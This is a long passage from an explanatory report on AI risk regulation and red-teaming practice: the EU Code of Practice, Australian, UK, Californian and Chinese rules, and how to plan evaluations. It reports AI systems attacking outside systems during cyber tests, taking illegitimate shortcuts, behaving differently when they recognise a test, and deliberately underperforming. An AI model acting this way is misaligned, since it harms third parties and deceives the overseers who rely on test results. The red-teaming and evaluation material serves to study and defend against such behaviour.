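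There is little evidence that a strict ranking would work better for AI. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and the experts considered a broad range of them effective and technically feasible. One of the three that stood out, reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, does not change a model's design. But the survey recorded expert opinion, not how much harm each measure prevented.

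### Who answers for the risk

A risk tends to get little attention when everyone at a company is responsible for it. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Signatories must describe these responsibilities in their Frameworks.

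The Code describes an arrangement that will normally suffice. A board committee provides oversight. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also be in charge of research or products. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role advises the board on whether the process is adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

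The separation matters most shortly before a launch. In the invented case, the head of product wants to release on time and owns the cyber risk. If the same person could also decide that long conversations were not worth testing, nobody would be in a position to object. A chief risk officer couldn't do much without engineers or computing power, so the Code also requires companies to give the people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing resources. It also calls for a healthy risk culture. Signs include that staff feel comfortable raising concerns in anonymous surveys and that the company does not retaliate against those who report risks to the authorities.

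The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on October 28, 2026, interprets all three parts of the commitment but concentrates on the division of responsibilities because clarification is most needed there. It analyzes the Code's wording, context and purpose, compares the requirements with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to produce a detailed checklist. The checklist does not change the law, but a provider whose arrangements differ from it would do well to document why.

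### Design duties for consumer services

Online safety laws are more concrete, partly because they deal with familiar features such as age checks and default settings. Australia has gone from principles to enforceable rules. Industry associations draft codes, and the regulator, eSafety, registers those that contain "appropriate community safeguards". eSafety's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) explains that the regulator registered six of eight drafts on the most harmful material and replaced the other two with its own standards. Those standards have been in force since December 22, 2024, and one of them covers websites, apps and some generative AI services.

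The heaviest duties fall on services that can generate "high impact" material, such as hardcore pornography or content that Australia bans outright. A service avoids this category if its controls make the risk of such output "immaterial", so good design can change which duties apply. A service within the category must prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It must also regularly test its models for the risk of misuse to produce exploitation material, and then "promptly" adjust them. It must have systems that detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs. Companies that build on someone else's model often can't inspect the training data and, according to a note in the standard, will have to rely on other available measures.

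A further set of codes protects children from legal but age-restricted material. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) reports that the codes apply from March 9, 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, must either stop generating sexually explicit content or introduce appropriate age checks. They must also offer crisis and mental health information. The duties depend partly on a service's own rules. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* gives the example of Facebook, whose terms already ban pornography, so its handling of pornography does not change.

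Industry drafted these codes too. The regulator, eSafety, says in its *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) that it will watch whether companies can keep to the protections "they have created for themselves".

eSafety questioned four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that none had meaningful age checks. They mostly relied on users to state their own age. Three did not direct users to crisis support after detecting talk of self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff and had not red-teamed all the models they used.

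The services changed after eSafety sent them formal notices in October 2025. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed the chat function for under-18s. Chub AI blocked Australian users, Chai ended free access to its companions, and Nomi promised better age checks. eSafety welcomed these moves, but their value varies widely. Removing chat for minors removes the hazard for those whose age the company identifies correctly. Requiring a subscription may deter children without a bank card, but it doesn't check their age. Blocking Australian users doesn't protect children in other countries.

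eSafety (2026) began its first enforcement action under the new codes about two months after they took effect. It gave a "nudify" service, which makes sexually explicit fakes from photos of real people, 14 days to keep children out. The company is based in Argentina, had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, and had ignored earlier approaches. The direction concerns children's access, so an age check might satisfy it while adults went on making the images. The EU's new ban on such systems is aimed at the images themselves.

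The UK's Online Safety Act aims to make services "safe by design". Companies must assess the risks of illegal content on their services and, where children are likely to use them, the risks to children. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of recommended measures, and a company that adopts these measures counts as complying. Where grooming is a risk, for example, the codes recommend default settings that stop strangers from messaging children. A company may choose other measures, but it must record what it did instead and how this meets the duty, which comes close to a legal requirement to explain why it rejected a design option.

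The UK's Online Safety Act is hard to apply to chatbots because Parliament wrote it mainly for platforms and search engines. In November 2024, Ofcom explained in an open letter that the Act covers chatbots that search the web, services where users share AI-made content with each other, and tools that generate pornography. A chatbot that only talked to one user at a time could fall outside the Act. The government announced in early 2026 that it would close this gap.

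California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, directly regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. They must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report on it to the state every year. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

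SB 243 gives extra protection to users the operator "knows" are minors, but it does not require age checks. An operator that never asks its users' ages may therefore owe that protection to fewer of them. Australia's codes avoid this problem by requiring operators of chatbots that can produce explicit material to check users' ages.

### The entry in the risk register

A risk register is a company's running list of risks, with the measures against each one and the people responsible. The entry below is for the provider in the invented case, as it might have looked shortly before the red team began work. All details and figures are invented, and none of the laws above requires this exact format.

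| Field | Entry for cyber misuse |
|---|---|
| Risk | A user gets help with an attack on computer systems that they could not have carried out alone |
| Source of the risk | The model's skill at writing and reviewing software, combined with public access |
| Who could suffer harm | Organisations whose systems come under attack, and people who depend on them, such as hospital patients |
| Scenario A | An unskilled user asks for help in a single request |
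| Scenario B | A user pursues the same aim over a long conversation |
| Scenario C | A user reaches the model through another company's product |
| Estimate without safeguards | Severity high, likelihood moderate; low confidence, because there are no data on long conversations |
| Rejected: filter security material out of the training data | In a trial on a smaller model, it found 31 percent fewer bugs in customers' code and still helped with most of the test attacks |
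| Rejected for now: vetted customers only | Would end the public chat product; the provider will reconsider it if the safeguard fails |
| Postponed: limit the length of conversations | Would interrupt long programming sessions; decide after testing scenario B |
| Chosen measures | Training the model to refuse, plus a separate filter on inputs and outputs |
| Information for users | Usage policy, and instructions for companies that build on the model |
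| Untested assumption | The safeguard works as well late in a conversation as at the start |
| Residual risk | Not yet judged; compare the test results with a pass mark set beforehand |
| Responsible | Head of product owns the risk; chief risk officer monitors it; board risk committee oversees; head of internal audit gives assurance |
| Evidence | Report on the filtering trial, minutes of the design meeting, drafts of the three scenarios |
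| Reopen the entry if | A scenario fails its test, the model gets new tools, or monitoring shows a new kind of misuse |

The untested assumption is probably the most useful line. Engineers who build a safeguard usually believe that it works throughout a conversation, and once they write this down, a tester can try to prove them wrong. The reason for rejecting the training-data filter is weaker than it looks, because the provider tried only a broad filter. It did a lot of damage for little benefit in the trial, but an official could fairly ask why the provider never tried a narrower one.

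When the safeguard fails in 28 of 200 long conversations, the provider has to mark the assumption as false and reopen the entry. It should keep the old version as a record of what it believed and when. The limit on conversation length, which had seemed a nuisance to programmers, is now worth testing properly. If the register had contained only the line "Cyber misuse: refusal training and filter in place", the 2 percent result from single requests would have seemed conclusive.

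## Planning and running a red-team exercise that counts as evidence

The 28 failures in 200 long conversations disproved the assumption in the provider's risk register, but they are poor evidence of how often the safeguard fails. If the testers improvised, dropped approaches that led nowhere and kept few notes, nobody could repeat their work or tell whether the 14 percent failure rate reflects the safeguard or the skill of the three testers. To get a figure that outsiders can use, the provider has to plan the exercise in advance.

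The Code of Practice describes what signatories' tests must achieve. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art model evaluations and lists red-teaming among the possible methods. Appendix 3.1 requires these evaluations to have three qualities:

- Internal validity: the result is accurate for the test setting. Large enough samples, repeated runs and controlled comparisons help to show this.
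- External validity: the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Providers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
- Reproducibility: another team with the same inputs, code and conditions would get consistent results.

These standards apply to the full assessment before release. Quicker checks during training are exempt.

NIST's July 2024 Generative AI Profile is voluntary and much looser. It advises developers to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them, and it warns that attempts to get around a model's safety rules may not measure reliability systematically. It does not specify which version of the model the red team should get. American developers can still adopt the Code's terms. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, drafted an example Framework that includes the Code's requirements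 on validity, open-ended testing and elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities). A developer that published those promises in California would have to keep them.

### The harm and the attacker

The plan starts with a scenario from the risk register, such as a user who seeks help with an attack over a long conversation. A narrow scenario gives a failure rate with a definite meaning. A broad one, such as "cyber misuse", covers more ground, but its failure rate combines clumsy questions from beginners with sustained attempts by professionals. Teams usually do better to measure several narrow scenarios separately and reserve some time for exploring beyond them.

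A narrow test misleads when a company presents it as a measure of the whole risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of a model that OpenAI released that September. The institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack systems outside them. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A team that had tried only the stricter instructions would have reported a rate of 0.4 percent instead of 12 percent.

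The plan must also specify the attacker's skill, time, money and tools. For model theft, the Code describes one class of attacker in concrete terms, as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. For misuse, Appendix 3.2 only requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the people in the scenario.

A company can save money by simulating a novice attacker, which is reasonable if novices are the real concern. But the result depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker makes. If the model fails on 2 percent of single requests, as the hypothetical provider measured, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its results by counting the model as successful against an attacker with *n* attempts only if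 it withstands all *n*.

### The version of the model and its tools

A provider usually has several versions of the same model, and each answers a different question.

| Version | What a test shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest safeguards | What an attacker could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the safeguards work |
| Refusal training only, with the filter off | How well the training works on its own | How often the product gives harmful help |
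| Complete product | What a user would experience | Which layer stopped the attack |

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give their testers adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Without this access, refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If the team records only the number of tasks solved, a model that refuses 50 programming tasks gets the same score as one that cannot solve them. The Code therefore also requires enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the scores.

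AISI switched off the filters on GPT-6 Astra's cyber activity to see what the model would attempt without them. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get around refusal training, without its production safeguards. OpenAI notes that this measures only one layer of protection. Such results can understate the safety of the complete product, but they are useful if the filter later breaks or a customer gets access without it.

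Testing a version that differs from the one released is the riskier mistake. Companies often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, but outside testers need time with it. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, received what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra. That may well have been good enough, but readers can't judge whether it was representative without knowing what changed afterwards. A new filter setting or a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) can matter as much as new training.

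Testers also need the tools that real users will have. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to match the expected use, including scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, run code and work through many steps). A model tested only in a plain chat window may appear harmless because it cannot test the code it writes.

Public reports vary widely in how they describe elicitation methods. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports, on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Appendix 3.2. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported using model versions trained to be helpful without refusing, but did not specify which tests used them. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not mention any elicitation methods in their reports, so readers cannot credit them for any they may have used.

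### Testers and time

Employees know the model and can start quickly, but they may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built the safeguard. Specialists in the harm being tested are better at judging whether an answer would help a real attacker. Members of the public try things that neither group would think of, though few can recognise a dangerous answer in a technical field. NIST's profile recommends teams with varied backgrounds and knowledge of the field in which people will use the system.

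The Code is more specific and requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable evidence includes a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a relevant field. These qualifications are only indicative, so a self-taught security specialist could qualify. A provider should record why it chose each person, particularly if the testers are employees, because outsiders may question their independence.

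Time is often the scarcest resource before a launch. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an adequate period for most risks and methods. That period covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors, running the tests and analysing the results. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat runs.

Apollo had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It found little misconduct, but concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short and the model often seemed to know it was being tested. That conclusion was right, and OpenAI's card is more credible for including it.

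### What the law lets testers do

A safety purpose does not make everything in a red-team test legal. Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case, because producing it is generally a crime even in a test. As of 2025, US federal law had no general exception for safety testing.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse material. The amendment would not protect a company that ran such tests without authorisation. Before testing, a developer should confirm that the provision and any regulations under it are in force, and that its authorisation covers the staff, the model and the handling of any images.

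Companies without authorisation have to rely on indirect evidence. They can test whether a filter blocks a prohibited request, stopping the process before the model generates anything. They can also test whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it depicts children in ordinary scenes, because a model that does both might combine them. Specialist organisations can help search the training data for known abuse images. None of this proves that the model is safe, so the record should state which direct test the company could not lawfully run. The Code allows a similar compromise for state secrets by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods.

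Cybersecurity tests have a different limit, because breaking into someone else's computer without permission is generally illegal, even when an AI model does it in a safety exercise. AISI refers to recent incidents in which models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In its test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real network. A provider can also use isolated computers that it owns, which are more realistic than a simulation but require much stricter security.

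### Scripts, attack programs and open-ended attempts

A script sends the same messages every time, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a model. However, it cannot react to an unexpected answer. Scripts also become outdated, and they lose value if the developer trains the model on them.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of hostile prompts written by AI models that were instructed to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Those earlier models did worse on the test, so part of the apparent improvement comes from how OpenAI built it. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data, which helps show whether the defence works on attacks GPT-6 Astra has not practised against.

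An automated attacker can adapt its approach after each answer and try again, thousands of times if the budget allows. OpenAI used such attackers to test longer conversations. They are cheaper than people and better than scripts at finding ways past a defence, but they tend to repeat known methods. NIST's profile notes that AI-led testing can cost less and that people and AI may each be better at finding different kinds of harm.

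Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for surprises without a fixed list. This kind of testing rarely produces a meaningful success rate. If a skilled tester finds a flaw on the third try and spends the rest of the day exploiting it, the share of successful attempts depends mostly on when the tester stops counting.

It therefore makes sense to start with human testers, turn their findings into scripts, and use automated attackers to vary the scripts. In the invented case, the improvised conversations suggest that length is the problem, but the testers may also have worded their requests more cleverly as they went on. The provider can separate these explanations by sending the same final request both on its own and after a long conversation about ordinary programming. If failures are more common after the long conversation, the wording of the request cannot be the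 reason.

### What counts as a failure, and who decides

The team should define a failure before it sees any results. The simplest definition counts every answer that isn't a refusal. Anyone can apply it, but it counts a general explanation of passwords the same as real help with a break-in. A definition based on whether the attack would succeed is closest to the harm, but it is also the slowest and most expensive to check. OpenAI used a definition between these two for its long conversations, scoring answers on whether they could "meaningfully facilitate" a harmful request. Judging that requires graders who know the field.

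Written grading rules help, but they leave room for judgement. *CART* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, includes the instructions for its AI grader. In tests across languages, a model fails if, for example, a translated or mixed-language request causes it to "omit important safety caveats". Two careful graders could still disagree about which caveats are important. A few borderline sample answers, some marked as passes and some as failures, would help more than another paragraph of rules.

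Automated graders are fast and cheap, but they can be consistently wrong. When OpenAI examined how well one AI model could detect what another had done, it reviewed surprising results by hand. In one test, most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitoring model and the grader, for example over which file operation had needed the user's permission, so the score did not measure detection alone. People should therefore check a random sample of an automated grader's decisions, including answers it passed, because checking only the failures will reveal false alarms but not missed attacks.

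Human graders need checking too. The Code suggests measuring how often they agree and "blinding" them, which means hiding information that could bias them. In the invented case, graders should not know whether a conversation comes from the current safeguard or a later one that their colleagues hope will do better.

### The log

The log should record the exact versions of the model, filter and system prompt, along with the settings, tools and every message, so that another engineer can rebuild any attempt. It should also include each grader's original decision and any change to the definition of failure. Teams should keep crashed and abandoned attempts, because deleting them can change the rate without anyone noticing. They should also limit access to the log, because others can use the record of a successful attack to repeat it.

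Complete logs also let readers check whether a company ran an evaluation under several conditions and published only the best score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that re-running evaluations this way can be done quickly and is good for marketing. They also criticised how GPT-6 Astra's system card described an internal test of made-up facts: "It doesn't even include the number of test items." Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a change of one percentage point represents one answer or a hundred.

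Honest mistakes can also make test results wrong. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it corrected the scores on a health test because it had set up the evaluation wrongly, and it recorded the correction in a public change log. A team that kept only its final scores would struggle to find such an error.

### When the model recognises the test

A red-team exercise assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes that doubtful. Appendix 3.2 of the Code addresses this by requiring techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

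In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The scores also depended on the questions used, and a set that worked well for one model could do hardly better than chance with another. A developer can run the same procedure on its own tests to see how easily a model spots them.

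There is good evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared four models' responses to requests in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue signalling a safety test. With the cue, the models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often on average, and harmless ones 3.9 points more often. Refusals rose even when the cue avoided the words "test" and "evaluation". A red team whose prompts look like a safety test may therefore report a lower attack success rate than real attackers would achieve.

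Another experiment supports the same conclusion, though its author calls it very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but only 7 percent after the author added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

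Researchers disagree about how to interpret signs that a model suspects it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals when models recognised a test, but reports this only as a correlation that varies from prompt to prompt. A dangerous request might make a model both suspect a test and refuse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which manipulating models' internal signals for test awareness changed whether the models complied with harmful requests. Awareness can therefore affect compliance, but counting how often a model mentions a test does not show how large the effect is.

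That gap matters for recent models. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the highest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI adjusted its refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance declined. Mowshowitz expects later versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. His prediction goes beyond the published rates, but planning for it is prudent.

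Anthropic has the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal state linked test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43 percent figure cannot correct the test results for test awareness.

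A model may also behave worse in a simulation than it would in reality if it believes its actions have no consequences. AISI could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, which often considered whether its environment was simulated. An attack in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence than one on a real system. It still deserves an explanation, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated and then went beyond their instructions.

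The most promising remedy for test awareness is to make tests resemble real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, removed the last step of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there. Explicit test awareness appeared in 9.6 percent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests, though the two setups differ too much for a precise comparison. Serious misconduct was 53 percent less frequent than with the previous model. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's output mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent, so explicit awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

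### The first result for long conversations

The provider in the invented case now runs its planned exercise. The exercise assumes an attacker who can program, has no experience breaking into computer systems, and is willing to spend an evening trying. The team tests the complete product in the version it intends to release, with the code tool switched on. To make the test harder to recognise, the team bases its 100 scripts on long programming sessions from an earlier product, with users' consent and without their personal details. Each script ends with a request for help attacking a fictional company, and the team runs each one ten times.

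The exercise takes 20 business days: eight to write and test the scripts, two to run them, six to grade the conversations and four to analyze the results. Grading needs the most people because one grader, at ten minutes per conversation, would spend about 167 hours on 1,000 conversations. The provider therefore divides the conversations among four pairs of graders. Both members grade all of their pair's conversations without seeing each other's decisions.

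The graders agree on 48 failures and disagree about 19 conversations. A security specialist who knows the written definition reads those 19 and classifies 12 as failures, which brings the total to 60, an attack success rate of 6 percent. Counting only unanimous failures would have given a rate of 4.8 percent, and counting every conversation that at least one grader marked as a failure would have given 6.7 percent. If the provider had promised a limit of 5 percent, as in the Californian example, whether it could release the model would have depended on its rule for settling disagreements, so it has to fix that rule in advance.

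| Invented test | Attempts | Failures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests, improvised | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Long conversations, improvised | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Final requests from the scripts, sent alone | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| The same requests at the end of scripted long conversations | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The scripted runs show that length itself weakens the safeguard, which failed three times as often when identical requests came after a long conversation. In 90 of the 1,000 long conversations, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and the safeguard failed in only one of them. Excluding those 90, it failed in 59 of 910 conversations, or 6.5 percent. The true effect could be larger, because the model may have recognised other conversations as tests without mentioning it.

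Nobody has changed the safeguard yet, so the fall from 14 to 6 percent is not an improvement. The improvising testers could respond to the model's answers and concentrate on whatever worked, while the scripts could not. The 6 percent figure is the better baseline for comparing versions, and the 14 percent figure is a warning about what a more adaptable attacker might achieve. The provider should report both figures, along with the number of attempts and how the team made them.

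## Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The provider in the invented case now has two failure rates for long conversations, 6 percent from its scripts and 14 percent from improvised attacks. It cannot use either to decide whether to release the model, because it has not decided what failure rate it would accept. If it waits until a better result comes in, it will be tempted to accept whatever that result is. China has tried to prevent this by setting one pass mark for every company, and the EU by requiring each provider to set and defend its own.

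### China's fixed numbers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In early 2024, a standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that gave this assessment a clear standard, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Out-Law's *China issues guidance for generative AI service providers* explains that companies could use it to assess themselves and officials could use it to assess the companies.

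A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, followed on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support filing, so a company that needs to file has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

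The standard lists 31 types of risk. Seventeen of them concern prohibited content and discrimination, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, or bias by age or region. The rest include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy, and serious errors in sensitive services such as medical information. Cyberattacks have no category of their own. The tests look like this:

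| What the test measures | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 or more | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% in each sample |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 or more | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 or more | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

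Only the 90 percent mark is in the main requirements. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, which also advises companies to update the questions at least once a month.

Without the limit on excessive refusals, a model could avoid giving unsafe answers by refusing every question. The questions a model must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't just block every sensitive topic. The EU's Code of Practice has no comparable limit.

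The filing includes test results as part of the security assessment. For each group of requirements, the appendix lists what to check and the expected results, and requires a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. Apart from a few optional items, one missed result makes the whole group non-compliant. A model with an 89 percent pass rate therefore fails on output safety even if it refuses exactly what it should.

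In a sample of 1,000, the 90 percent mark permits 100 unsafe answers. Ordinary users would see far fewer because the questions target known risks, and the mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. But the test counts all failures equally. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of the 50 questions that the appendix requires on terrorism. A model could fail every sampled question on terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, about 75 in all, and still pass. The refusal test makes this less likely because it allows only 15 wrong answers in 300.

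A more serious weakness is that the company writes the questions, so a poor model can reach 90 percent if they are easy. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require a different bank for the final assessment. A model may then learn to handle those questions without becoming much safer on others. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, also says in its introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard that it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

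### Limits that EU providers set themselves

Article 9(8) of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is what the test counts, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often that may happen. The customer that builds the hiring tool could take pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year gap in employment, count how often the tool ranks the one with the gap lower, and set a limit of 1 percent of pairs.

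"Prior defined" means that the customer must choose both before it tests. The paragraph doesn't specify how long before, so the best proof is a document dated before the first result. An official could still object that a limit of 30 percent is unsuitable for a hiring tool, but would have to argue this from the tool's purpose, because the Act contains no number to compare it with.

The Code of Practice has a more elaborate procedure for general-purpose models. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers, levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company plans for it. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks they are all required to examine, but may use different acceptance criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.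 They must then justify how their tiers or criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

A model in a high cyber tier would be dangerous without safeguards, but the tier doesn't measure how often those safeguards fail, so it can't serve as their pass mark. The Code requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" without setting a failure rate, and it accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore measure a model's tier precisely and still rely on judgement to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

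The signatory must also leave a safety margin between the measured risk and the acceptable limit, to allow for errors. The margin must account for abilities that improve after testing, abilities the tests missed, and users who bypass or disable the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment. It must do the same if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

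### The limits companies have chosen

In METR's example Framework, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier is measurable, so two teams using the same challenges should reach similar conclusions, though METR does not claim that the tier or its mitigations would keep people safe.

Companies' actual tiers are vaguer. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the highest of three cyber tiers if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI writes that it sets performance levels for its tests beforehand, but the published tiers don't include those levels. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment".

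In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It does put numbers on one threshold, the automation of AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of such automation. Deciding what caused the doubling would still take a good deal of judgement.

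OpenAI's safety margin is easier to follow. It has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model even during development, so the cautious rule gave the company a reason to apply them more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI still released the model in September, since reaching the top tier increased the protection it needed but did not prohibit a release.

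Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it remains far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company might also change it because it had become inconvenient, so the reason for each change matters.

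Google also considers what other companies have released, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few mitigations are already public. This may well be true, but it lets one company use another's weak safeguards to justify its own.

A developer can also drop a limit it set for itself. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) contained two numerical pass marks. To pass, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, about an earlier version with the same marks, objected that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks, which could make an enormous difference to the result. It described the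 marks as almost meaningless as evidence of safety.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, omits both numbers. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and refers to risk tiers without listing them. The fuller version that signatories must give the AI Office may contain these details, but the public can no longer check a result against a number.

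Anthropic has loosened a different kind of limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before the next capability level. The version Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument about how companies should behave, but the new policy leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to.

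### Fixed against self-set limits

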